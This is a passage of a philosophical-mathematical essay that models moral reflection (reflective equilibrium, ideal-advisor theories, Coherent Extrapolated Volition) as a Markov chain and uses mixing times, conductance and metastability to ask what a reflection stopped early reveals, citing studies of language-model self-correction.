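# Mixing times, metastable states and what a reflection stopped early shows about idealized values

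## Reflection as a random process with a long-run distribution

Idealized values are the values that a person or group would hold after reflection under specified better conditions, such as fuller information, more time and fewer mistakes in reasoning. Some theories in moral philosophy, and one well-known proposal for the goals of a very powerful AI, treat these as the values that count, rather than a person's present opinions. The usual motive is distrust of present opinions, which are partly accidents of history and personality that reflection is supposed to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes what people actually accept as "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality".

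If chance plays a part in reflection, the length of the reflection affects how well it removes the influence of its starting point. A random process that runs for a short time still depends on where it started, and probability theory has exact measures of how long that dependence lasts.

### Three theories that define values by reflection

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments that someone makes while well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. The deliberator looks for general principles that fit these judgments and, where the two clash, revises one or the other until they agree. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the deliberator weighs every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it, though Rawls doubted that anyone could fully do this.

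Ideal-advisor theories, which Peter Railton defended in the 1980s, are mostly about what is good for a person. They hold that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would want it for you as you are now. They rely on what the advisor would recommend, not what the advisor would enjoy, because becoming informed and rational may have greatly changed the advisor's tastes.

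In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed in these ways together. He limited the proposal to matters on which the extrapolation converges and different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

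### Why the result may be random

In simple cases reflection has one obvious end. Yudkowsky's character Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and a Fred who knew this would ask for box B. But suppose the question is what the code of a well-designed AI should look like, and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He now needs years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he cannot yet pose. Yudkowsky expects different "Everett branches" of Fred to write different AIs. (These are the versions of Fred that exist side by side, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, when chance events fall out differently.)

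Yudkowsky's word for this is *spread*. Someone might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or might have a 30% chance of wanting one, where the outcome depends on factors that are physically random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute. Only the physically random factors involve chance in the strict sense; in the other two cases, the probability expresses the forecaster's ignorance. Spread can also compound, because someone who has not settled what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into what Yudkowsky guesses could be hundreds or millions of later decisions.

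Chance experiences are one source of spread, and the order of arguments is another. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a seminar handout, presents the narrow form of Rawls's method as a recipe in which the deliberator revises one of the conflicting elements whenever judgments and principles conflict. The deliberator chooses which element to revise, and each choice changes the beliefs to which the next argument applies. Suppose a reader with welfarist leanings comes first to the experience machine, a thought experiment about plugging into a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and gives up the principle that only felt happiness matters. Later objections to that principle no longer apply to anything she believes. Had she read them first, she might have repaired the principle and kept most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that arguments against a principle lead to new variants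 of it, which lead to new arguments, so the reading list also depends on the path. Some philosophers propose a "directed" reflective equilibrium with a set sequence of cases. Where nobody sets the sequence, it is reasonable to treat it as random. None of this establishes how large the effect is in real people, which is an empirical question.

Simulating a deliberation adds further randomness. A language model that writes out a person's reasoning ordinarily picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs from the same starting text can diverge early and reach different conclusions.

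Game theorists already use similar models for groups. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) studies a process in which one randomly chosen player at a time picks a new strategy, with a probability that rises with the payoff. A parameter β sets how strongly payoff matters. At β = 0 the player ignores payoff, and as β grows without limit the player always picks the best reply. The noise represents limited knowledge and computing power. The same modelling idea applies to reflection on values, although reflection is not a game of this sort. A reflector tends to move toward positions that fit better with her other beliefs, but sometimes moves to one that fits worse.

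If any of this is right, "the values that reflection leads to" does not pick out one set of values. It picks out a probability distribution over sets of values, and that distribution changes as reflection goes on. (Whether any such distribution has authority over anyone is a separate matter, which comes later.)

### The vocabulary

Suppose reflection proceeds in steps. A *state* is one complete value position that the reflecting person, group or model can occupy. The *transition rule* P gives the probability P(x, y) of moving from any state x to any state y in one step. The probabilities out of each state, including the probability of staying there, add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state, not on how the process got there.

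The starting state and the transition rule together determine the probability of each state after any number of steps. If μ is the current distribution, the probability of state y one step later is Σ μ(x)P(x, y), summed over all states x.

The *stationary distribution*, written π, is the distribution that one more step leaves unchanged:

π(y) = Σ π(x)P(x, y) for every state y.

In a very large population of reflectors who all follow the same transition rule, if π describes the share in each position today, individuals will still change their minds tomorrow, but the shares will stay the same. A stationary distribution therefore does not mean that any one reflector has settled. This fits an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, which notes that an equilibrium carries no assurance of stability, because new elements may arise in our thinking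 and lead us to modify it.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common. If the distribution of the reflector's final position is 0.05 from π, any statement about that position has a probability within five percentage points of its long-run value.

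The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the distribution is within 1/4 of π in total variation distance, from the worst starting state. In the words of Anderson, Duanmu and Smith (2016), in *Mixing Times and Hitting Times for General Markov Processes*, it measures the steps a process needs to "(approximately) forget its initial condition". The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and a fairly harmless one. After two mixing times the distance is at most 1/4, after three at most 1/8, and each further mixing time halves the bound again. (The formula gives only 1/2 after the first, which is weaker than the definition.)

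The *relaxation time* describes the slowest part of the approach to π. The gap between the current distribution and π is a sum of components, each of which shrinks by its own constant factor at every step. These factors are the eigenvalues of the transition rule other than 1. The component whose eigenvalue λ has the largest absolute value lasts longest, and the relaxation time is 1/(1 − |λ|). If this component keeps 99% of its size at each step, the relaxation time is 1/0.01 = 100 steps, and after 100 steps the component is down to about 37% of its original size.

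The *horizon* is the number of steps a deliberation runs before it stops. It depends on the patience or budget of whoever runs the deliberation, while the mixing time and the relaxation time are properties of the transition rule.

### The convergence theorem

Levin and Peres (2017), in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, describe the goal of the modern theory as determining how fast such processes approach their stationary distribution. The result that makes this a sensible goal is the convergence theorem. Take a process with finitely many states that meets two conditions:

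- The process can get from every state to every other state, in some number of steps.
- The process has no fixed period, meaning that its possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than 1.

Then the process has exactly one stationary distribution π, and its distribution converges to π from every starting state. There are constants C > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that, from every starting state, the total variation distance between the process's distribution after t steps and π is at most C × α^t.

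The proof uses the fact that, under the two conditions, there is some number r such that the process can get from any state to any other in exactly r steps. There is therefore a small number δ > 0 such that the chance of being at y after r steps is at least δπ(y), wherever the process began. So we can treat each block of r steps as drawing a fresh state from π with probability δ, and moving by some leftover rule with probability 1 − δ. After a fresh draw, the starting state no longer matters, because further steps leave the distribution π unchanged. The chance that k blocks go by without a fresh draw is (1 − δ)^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows, and the distance from π after k blocks is at most that.

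Both conditions can fail. A creed that nobody leaves once converted is an *absorbing state*. With two such creeds, there is more than one stationary distribution, and where a reflector ends up can depend on where she started. The second condition fails for someone who switches sides at every step, because after any even number of steps, however large, she is back on the side she began on. This second failure is easier to rule out because, given the first condition, it is enough that some state has a positive chance of staying put for a step.

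The first condition is a substantive assumption about how people reflect. Narrow reflective equilibrium permits only minor changes to initial judgments, so most starting points would be out of reach of one another. The condition fits better with the radical version that Michael DePaul describes, in which someone may undergo a moral conversion and come to accept the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche. Even then, the theorem also requires that the convert be able to return to their earlier views.

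### An example with four positions

Suppose a reflector moves among four states. Positions A1 and A2 put welfare first and differ on a lesser point. Positions B1 and B2 put liberty first and differ on another lesser point. The two positions within a pair are close, and the reflector switches between them with probability 0.2 a step. Moves between the pairs are rare. She crosses from either A position to B with probability 0.001 a step, and from either B position to A with probability 0.00025. When she crosses, she is equally likely to land on either position in the new pair. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

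| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.799 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.799 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| B1 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.79975 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.2 | 0.79975 |

Every entry is above zero, so both conditions of the theorem hold and there is a single π. To find it, write π(A) for the total probability of A1 and A2. The shares can only stay constant if as much probability crosses from A to B at each step as crosses back:

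π(A) × 0.001 = (1 − π(A)) × 0.00025

This gives π(A) = 0.00025/0.00125 = 0.2, and so π(B) = 0.8. By symmetry, A1 and A2 have 0.1 each, and B1 and B2 have 0.4 each. The same result follows from the average length of a stay, which is 1,000 steps in A and 4,000 in B. Over a very long time, a reflector therefore spends one step in five in A.

The process is also *reversible*, which means that under π each move is as frequent as its reverse. For instance, the move from A1 to B1 has frequency 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005, and the move from B1 to A1 has frequency 0.4 × 0.000125 = 0.00005.

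Now follow a reflector who starts in A. Let a(t) be her chance of being in A at step t. Crossing is equally likely from A1 and A2, so one can ignore which of them she is in:

a(t + 1) = 0.999 × a(t) + 0.00025 × (1 − a(t)) = 0.00025 + 0.99875 × a(t)

Subtracting 0.2 from both sides leaves a(t + 1) − 0.2 = 0.99875 × (a(t) − 0.2). The gap between her chance of being in A and its long-run value therefore keeps 99.875% of its size at every step. Since she starts with a(0) = 1,

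a(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99875^t.

The factor 0.99875 is the largest eigenvalue after 1, so the relaxation time is 1/0.00125 = 800 steps. For the mixing time, set the remaining gap 0.8 × 0.99875^t equal to 1/4 and solve for t, which gives about 930. (For reversible processes there is a general check on such figures. The mixing time lies between ln 2 times the relaxation time less one, and ln(4/p) times the relaxation time, where p is the smallest probability in π. Here those limits are about 554 and 2,951.)

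The fresh-draw picture fits this example exactly. At each step, with probability 0.00125, the reflector replaces her position with a new draw from π. Otherwise she stays within her pair. This reproduces the crossing rates, because 0.00125 × 0.8 = 0.001 and 0.00125 × 0.2 = 0.00025. The first fresh draw takes 800 steps on average, and she cannot leave her starting pair before then.

The table below follows a reflector who starts at A1.

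| Step | Chance of being in A | Chance of no fresh draw yet | Distance from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

B overtakes A as the likelier place to find her only at step 785.

The swaps within a pair run on a different clock. The difference between her chance of being at A1 and her chance of being at A2 is 0.599^t, which is about 0.6 after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.006 after ten. At step 10 she is at A1 with probability 0.498 and at A2 with probability 0.492, and each of the B positions has about 0.005. Her starting point within the pair has stopped mattering, while her starting pair still settles almost everything. (A pair like this is a metastable set, a group of states within which the process settles quickly and which it leaves only after a very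 long time.)

The mixing time of 930 steps is for the worst start, and other starts can get close to π much sooner. A reflector who starts at B1 is within 1/4 of π by step 3, because π already puts most of its weight on B. So two people with the same transition rule, and therefore the same long-run distribution, can still disagree for a long time. After 100 steps, the one who started in A is still in A with probability 0.91, and the one who started in B is still in B with probability 0.98.

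Game theorists met the same difficulty with the logit dynamics. The stationary distribution had looked attractive as a prediction of play because it is unique and doesn't depend on the starting strategies. But in some games the mixing time grows exponentially with the number of players, and Auletta and colleagues conclude that the distribution then "loses its appeal as equilibrium concept", since the players may take too long to get close to it. This makes it of little use for predicting behaviour. It is less clear that a theory of idealized values should give up the long-run distribution for the same reason, since Rawls described an ideal that he doubted anyone could reach.

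Suppose someone has the transcript of a 100-step deliberation that began at A1 and ended with welfare first, as nine in ten such deliberations would. In the long run, the same transition rule puts liberty first four times out of five. Which of these answers does the transcript give any reason to believe?

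## Checking whether a reflection can be modelled this way

Unlike the four-position example, a transcript does not come with a transition rule. Modelling the transcript requires deciding what counts as a state and what counts as a step, then checking whether the assumptions behind π hold. If they fail, there may be no long-run answer to compare the transcript with.

### What counts as a state

A state is a complete value position, which nobody can read off a transcript. Readers instead give each passage a label such as "welfare first" and ignore the rest, so one label covers many states. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) says that merging states in this way "typically disrupts the Markov property". The next label may depend on earlier labels even if the next state depends only on the present state.

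This happens in the four-position example if a reader thinks A2 and B1 sound alike and labels both "moderate". A moderate who held A1 one step earlier is almost certainly at A2, and her chance of moving to A1 next is about 0.2. If she held B2 one step earlier, she is almost certainly at B1, and the chance is about 0.00025. Her previous position therefore changes the chance by a factor of about 800, even though the label is the same.

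*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the exact condition for safe grouping, which the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found. For any two groups Y and Z, the total probability of moving into Z in one step must be the same from every state in Y. In their model of nice, rainy and snowy days, rain and snow can form a single group, "bad weather", because a nice day is equally likely to follow either.

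Grouping the four positions into A and B passes this test. The chance of crossing to B is 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.001 from either A1 or A2, and the chance of crossing to A is 0.00025 from either B1 or B2. A grouping that passes also preserves the long-run distribution and reversibility (Chakraborty, 2026, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*), so π(A) = π(A1) + π(A2).

Memory causes a similar problem. Two people may both put welfare first, but if only one of them has heard of the experience machine, they are not equally likely to change their minds next week. Including the arguments a person remembers in her state solves this in principle, but it creates so many states that hardly anyone visits the same one twice, and then nobody can estimate transition probabilities by counting. A practical compromise is to keep the coarse labels and check them by grouping the occurrences of each label by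 the label that came before, then seeing whether what comes next differs between groups.

### What counts as a step

A step could be one argument heard, one evening's discussion or one call to a language model, and the choice changes every figure that follows. If the 800 steps of the earlier relaxation time are arguments, and a session covers ten arguments, the relaxation time is about 80 sessions. A run of 100 sessions is then longer than the relaxation time, although it would seem far too short to someone who compared 100 sessions with 800 arguments without converting the units.

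Some choices of step distort the process. If a biographer counts only changes of mind as steps, a record of someone moving between A and B will alternate at every step, so A and B will each make up half of it. The true shares of 0.2 and 0.8 depend on how long the person stays in each state, which this record leaves out.

For a language model, the finest choice is one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, take this step and treat the whole text in the model's context window as the state. The context window is the recent text, at most K tokens of it, on which the model bases its next token. With this choice the next state does depend only on the present one, since the model has nothing else to go on. They prove that the process has a single stationary distribution. After n tokens, where n is at least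 K, the probability of any given text differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens.

The bound is discouraging for anyone planning a run. Until n reaches 2K, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so it rules nothing out. A deliberation that has not yet filled the window is in fact at that distance from π, because π gives all its probability to full windows. The bound then falls at a rate that depends on ε. With a vocabulary of T tokens there are T^K possible full windows, so ε cannot exceed 1/T^K, which is extremely small for a real model. Even if ε were one in a million and the window only 1,000 tokens long, the bound would take about 700 million tokens to fall to 1/4.

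But this is an upper limit on the gap, so it does not show that real models converge this slowly. Zekri and colleagues measured convergence directly in a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. The model converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million. (Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens.) The views in a text may also settle long before the text does, because grouping texts by the view they express cannot increase the distance from π. So the bound gives no usable run length for a deliberation about values, and finding one requires measuring how fast the views themselves change.

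A whole round of reflection is usually a more convenient step than a single call. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues had a model check its current answer to a mathematics problem, write a short report on the errors, and then revise the answer. Each round takes two calls, but only the revised answer carries over to the next round. If each call were a step, the state would also have to include the report halfway through a round.

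### Whether the rule stays fixed

Every result so far assumes one transition rule for the whole run. People who reflect for decades learn new facts, grow old and live through changes in their society, and any of these can alter which arguments persuade them. Suppose the crossing rates between A and B swap every 1,000 steps, as they might if the public mood alternated. The long-run share of A is 0.2 under one rule and 0.8 under the other. The reflector's chance of being in A eventually swings between about 0.33 and 0.67 without reaching either value, and no single π describes her.

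If the rule for moving between states changes over time, adding more to the state sometimes gives a fixed rule. For example, the state can include the public mood if the mood changes at random with fixed probabilities. Ageing is harder to handle because nobody returns to an earlier age. A simulated deliberation can hold the facts and the reflector's age constant. However, a language model that rewrites its own instructions changes its rule as it goes, unless the state includes those instructions.

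There is some evidence that the rule can stay fixed in language models, at least over short runs. Liu and colleagues describe their rounds with just two states, correct and incorrect. Let p be the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer and q the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

π(correct) = p/(p + q), and the eigenvalue that sets the speed of convergence is 1 − p − q.

These are the formulas of the four-position example after grouping, with B in place of "correct". Setting p = 0.001 and q = 0.00025 gives the earlier long-run share of 0.8 and factor of 0.99875. The share depends only on the ratio of p to q, and the speed depends on their sum. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the long-run share is still 0.8, but the relaxation time is 4 rounds instead of 800.

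Liu and colleagues applied this to a small model and 60 competition problems. Majority voting over 128 attempts failed on nine of them, but voting after up to 80 rounds of reflection solved five of those nine. The model failed one geometry problem in all 128 direct attempts, but about a quarter of its answers from the last ten rounds of reflection were correct. Average accuracy on the hard problems was still rising after 80 rounds, as the formula predicts when p and q are both small.

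Modelling a reflection this way assumes that p and q stay the same from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the equivalent assumption on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the two rates from a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and found that the predictions fitted closely. For Llama3-8B, they report that the rates hardly changed between rounds. They also set that model's initial accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, and it ended at the same accuracy each time.

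That is good support for the two-state model, but only over five rounds and on questions with an answer key. Grouping all wrong answers as "incorrect" is also safe only if each has the same chance of being corrected. That may not hold, because a model revises a particular answer, and a near miss is presumably easier to correct than a hopeless attempt. Values have no answer key, so the two labels would have to be something a reader can observe, such as "welfare first" and "liberty first".

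### Positions that end reflection

Some value positions rule out further reflection. A convert may come to believe that doubt is a sin, or that one book has settled every question. If such a position is added to the four-position example, and the reflector can enter it from any other position with probability 0.0001 per step, every run eventually enters it and stays there. All of π is then on that position, however implausible it is. Only about 1% of 100-step runs would enter it, so a single transcript would probably give no sign that it exists.

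A stopping rule can also create absorbing states that the designer of a deliberation didn't intend. Liu and colleagues examined an earlier procedure that accepts an answer once it passes the model's own check five times in a row, and gives up after ten failures in a row. It solved two of the nine hard problems, while their own procedure, which has neither rule, solved five. They also analysed a version of the earlier procedure that never gives up. If a wrong answer is at least as likely to pass five checks in a row as a revision is to correct it, a run that starts from a wrong answer ends with a right one no more than half the time. An overconfident person who stops deliberating when she is satisfied has much the same problem.

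A group of positions can trap a process too. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes*, Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 12 facts about the tumour from each of 217 pathology reports. The model then reviewed its entries for consistency in up to 16 rounds. After round 10, the entries for 193 reports had settled, but in the other 24 the model kept switching one or two entries between two values. In one, it alternated between two descriptions of how far the tumour had spread.

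This switching is deterministic, because Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that the same input would always produce the same output. A deterministic process repeats forever once it returns to an earlier state, but the state here includes more than the current entries, because the model also read its entries from previous rounds. A process that alternates between two values has a stationary distribution that gives each value probability 1/2, but it never converges to that distribution because its period is fixed. The reported value would depend on whether the process was stopped at round 10 or round 11, so a summary should give both values.

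A model can also escape some traps, but only rarely. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave three models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked for another such word, which then became a new starting word. In 20,000 generations each, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 5. Claude usually went straight to "ATTITUDE". Of 3,542 attempts from there, 62 produced a different valid word, and the rest were invalid or repeated "ATTITUDE". With GPT-5 Nano, 630 of the 645 words could all reach one another. Song and colleagues never sampled from the other 15, so we can't tell from their data whether those words lead to any others.

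### Whether the process is reversible

Reversibility requires each move to be as frequent as its opposite. This looks doubtful for reflection, because a decisive counterexample is hard to unlearn. Someone might hold a simple principle, come to doubt it because of a counterexample, and then work out a repaired version. Over the years she might forget why she made the repairs and drift back to the simple principle. She would then go round this loop far more often in one direction than in the other.

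Such a process can still have a long-run distribution. If each forward move in the loop has probability 0.3, each backward move 0.1, and staying put 0.6, both conditions of the convergence theorem hold, and π gives each of the three positions probability 1/3. But forward moves are three times as frequent as backward ones. Chakraborty gives a chemical parallel in which someone keeps adding one substance to a beaker and removing the product. The concentrations stay constant, as they would at equilibrium, but material keeps flowing through the beaker.

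So an irreversible chain still has a π, but the earlier check on mixing times and some methods for recovering π from incomplete runs no longer apply. We can test for reversibility without knowing π. In a reversible chain, the product of the transition probabilities around any loop of states is the same in both directions. In the example, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 one way and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 the other, so the chain is irreversible.

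Coarse labels can make an irreversible process look reversible. Any stationary process with only two states is reversible, because crossings between them must alternate in direction. The two-state models of Liu and Yang are therefore not evidence that reflection is reversible. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on distributed systems, cites several results of this kind, including one in which a process without detailed balance looks reversible after simplification.

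Song and colleagues ran the loop test on GPT-5 Nano's words. In the 140 triples of words with measured transitions between every pair, the two directions agreed within sampling error. They then studied an agent, built from several language models, that proposes formulas to fit data. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and used them to fit one number V to each formula. If the process is reversible, the logarithm of P(f, g)/P(g, f) equals V(f) − V(g) for every pair of formulas f and g. The correlation between the two sides was 0.92. It was 0.37 and 0.43 for two control agents whose states were strings of random digits.

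Fitting V produces some correlation by itself, so Song and colleagues calculated each task's expected score with randomized transitions and with perfectly reversible ones. These reference values were 0.00 and 0.97 for the formulas. GPT-5 Nano's words scored 0.77, against reference values of 0.15 and 0.90, and the lowest-scoring of three further tasks scored 0.58, against 0.17 and 0.88. The processes are therefore roughly reversible, with real departures from perfect reversibility.

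There are two reasons not to carry this over to reflection on values. First, the correlation for the formulas is based on 1,317 pairs with more than one transition in each direction, while 18,935 pairs had transitions in one direction only. Song and colleagues argue that most of these one-way pairs are compatible with reversibility, since many of the moves occurred only once. But a decisive counterexample would also appear as a one-way pair, so the test is weakest where reflection is most likely to fail it. Second, the tasks gave the models little to unlearn. A model that sees only the current word can return to the previous one with no memory of having left it, but a person who remembers an argument can't return to an earlier view that way.

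### Reasons and chance

Reflection can respond to reasons and still be modelled as a random process. A philosopher may object that changing one's mind in response to a good argument is nothing like rolling a die. But a transition rule gives only the probability of each revision, whatever produces it. In the logit dynamics, for instance, each choice depends on both chance and payoff. A reflector could respond perfectly to every argument and still follow a random path, because the argument she meets next depends on chance. If nothing is left to chance, the rule gives probability 1 to one move from each state.

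The model does not distinguish good reasons from other influences, so a steady tendency toward a position is not evidence that the position is right. The formula-writing agent clearly tended toward formulas with a lower V, which is where about 70% of its more probable moves went. But Song and colleagues stress that the formulas it favoured did not necessarily fit the data better.

The objection is stronger when it concerns memory. Someone who responds to reasons also remembers them, and an argument she has refuted stays refuted. If she never forgets a reason, she can't return to an earlier state after learning something new. With a finite supply of arguments she eventually stops, and where she stops may permanently depend on where she began and what she read first. Waiting longer would not make her starting point matter less, so the quantity to estimate is the probability of each final position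 given where she actually started.

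## Comparing the length of the run with the mixing time

If a reflector can forget reasons and return to earlier views, a longer run weakens the influence of her starting point. How much depends on the length of the run relative to the mixing time. In the four-position example, the mixing time was about 930 steps because crossings between A and B were so rare. Most slow mixing has a similar cause.

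### Sets that are hard to leave

The *conductance* of a set of states S is the probability that the process leaves S in one step, if it starts in S with the probabilities that π gives to the states there:

Φ(S) = Σ π(x)P(x, y) / π(S), summed over all x in S and all y outside S.

The conductance of the whole process, Φ*, is the smallest value of Φ(S) among sets that hold at most half of π. In the four-position example, Φ* is the conductance of A, 0.001. B is even harder to leave, but it doesn't count because it holds more than half of π.

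Levin and Peres, who call conductance the bottleneck ratio, prove that a low value makes mixing slow. If the process starts inside S with the probabilities just described, at most a fraction Φ(S) of the probability leaves S in each step, so after t steps the probability of being outside S is at most t × Φ(S). But π puts at least half its weight outside S. The distance from π is therefore at least 1/2 − t × Φ(S), which stays above 1/4 until t reaches 1/(4Φ(S)). So the mixing time is at least 1/(4Φ*), or 250 steps in the example. The proof doesn't assume reversibility, which is useful because reflection may not be reversible.

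For reversible processes there is also a limit in the other direction. Cheeger's bound, as Jayakumar, Lokhov and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples*, give it, is

2Φ* ≥ 1 − λ ≥ Φ*²/2,

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition rule. As long as no negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value, the relaxation time lies between 1/(2Φ*) and 2/Φ*². In the example these limits are 500 and 2 million steps, and the true figure is 800. The upper limit is far too loose for planning a run. Its value is theoretical, because it means that a reversible process with a long relaxation time must contain a set that is hard to leave.

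Jayakumar and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of steps that depends on the starting distribution. If that distribution is at distance D from π and one step changes it by η, both in total variation distance, the process needs at least (D − 1/4)/η steps to come within 1/4 of π. For a reflector who is equally likely to start at A1 or A2, D is 0.8 and η is 0.001, so she needs at least 550 steps.

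All of these formulas require the transition rule or π, and someone with one transcript has neither. That person can instead ask what kind of reflection would contain such a bottleneck.

### Judgments that support one another

Reflective equilibrium aims at coherence, and coherence can itself create a bottleneck. Suppose a reflector holds n yes-or-no judgments, and two coherent systems of values, X and Y, give opposite verdicts on every question. At each step she picks one judgment at random and reconsiders it in the light of the others. Let s be the number of other judgments that agree with X, minus the number that agree with Y, divided by n. She adopts X's verdict with probability

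1/(1 + e^(−2βs)),

and otherwise adopts Y's. The parameter β, the coupling, sets how strongly her other judgments influence the one under review. A *round* is n steps, enough to reconsider each judgment once on average.

Physicists devised this model for magnets and call it the Curie–Weiss model. They call the updating rule Glauber dynamics. Auletta and colleagues point out that this rule is also a case of the logit dynamics, in which each magnet (here, each judgment) is a player that does better by matching the others.

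At coupling 1.5, if 60% of her judgments agree with X, the judgment under review has about a 65% chance of agreeing with X, so a small majority for X tends to grow. It stops growing at about 93%, where the chance of adopting X's verdict equals the share of judgments that already agree with X. At coupling 0.5, the same 60% majority makes that chance only 55%, so the majority shrinks back toward an even split. Small majorities switch from shrinking to growing at a coupling of exactly 1.

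To see how hard it is to get from X to Y at coupling 1.5, we can compare the long-run probabilities of the positions along the way. Let x be the share of her judgments that agree with X, and let m = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 (all Y) to 1 (all X). The long-run probability of a given share is proportional to the number of ways of choosing which judgments agree with X, multiplied by e^(βnm²/2), a factor that favours coherence. For large n, the logarithm of this product, divided by n, is close to

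F(m) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + βm²/2.

The terms in x measure how many arrangements there are, and the last term measures coherence.

| Position | Arrangements | Coherence | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (m = 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 93% agree with one system (m = 0.859) | 0.255 | 0.553 | 0.808 |

There are far more ways to be evenly split than to be coherent, but at this coupling the greater weight of each coherent state outweighs their smaller number. The difference in F is 0.115, so with n judgments the even split is less probable than the neighbourhood of either system by a factor of roughly e^(0.115n). A reflector who changes one judgment at a time must pass through an even split to get from X to Y, and this bottleneck narrows exponentially as n grows.

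Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, prove that for couplings above 1 the mixing time is of order

(n/(β − 1)) × exp((n/2) ∫ ln[(1 + g(u))/(1 − g(u))] du) steps,

where g(u) = (tanh βu − u)/(1 − u tanh βu) and the integral runs from 0 to the value of m at which the majority stops growing. The logarithm simplifies to 2(βu − artanh u), which is twice the slope of F. The exponent is therefore n times the difference in F, which again gives 0.115n. The factor in front is proportional to n steps, or a fixed number of rounds.

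"Of order" does not specify that number. For large n, the standard formula for processes that move one place at a time gives a mean crossing time of about 11 × e^(0.115n) rounds. Adding up the exact terms gives slightly higher figures for small n.

| Judgments | e^(0.115n) | Mean time to cross from one system to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 140 rounds |
| 50 | 320 | 4,000 rounds |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.2 million rounds |
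| 200 | 10 billion | 120 billion rounds |

Since the two systems are equally hard to leave, the relaxation time is half the mean crossing time, or about 2,000 rounds for 50 judgments. The mixing time is about 1,400 rounds. (Cheeger's bound would place the relaxation time between 145 rounds and 8.4 million.)

*Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) shows that when the coupling β is below 1, the mixing time is about n ln n/(2(1 − β)) steps. At a coupling of 0.5 this is ln n rounds, so 200 judgments need only about five. At a coupling of exactly 1, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the square root of n.

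The crossing time also depends strongly on the coupling once the coupling is above 1. At coupling 1.1 the difference in F is 0.0067, which is hardly a barrier for 50 judgments, since e^(0.0067 × 50) is about 1.4. At coupling 2 the difference is 0.327, and the exponential factor is about 12 million. So we can infer little about someone's mixing time from the number of judgments she holds unless we also know how strongly those judgments support one another.

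The model also assumes that every judgment supports every other equally. In practice, a view about promising probably depends on a few related views and hardly at all on views about animal welfare. *Exploring metastability in Ising models* (Jacquier, 2025) reviews work on magnets in which each atom affects only its neighbours. At low temperature, such a magnet reverses only after a *critical droplet* forms, which is a patch of reversed atoms large enough to keep growing. If one system of beliefs is somewhat better supported than the other, a reflector with loosely connected beliefs might need to revise only one such patch against resistance, and the rest would follow. The barrier would then depend on the size of the patch rather than the total number of judgments. The figures in the table are best read as describing the case in which all judgments support one another equally.

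### Starting points that converge early

The mixing time can greatly overstate how long a particular reflector needs, because it describes the worst starting state. Auletta and colleagues give an extreme case with three states, which we can call "undecided", "conviction 1" and "conviction 2". From any state, the next state is "undecided" with a small probability ε. Otherwise, a reflector with a conviction keeps it, and an undecided reflector adopts either conviction with equal probability.

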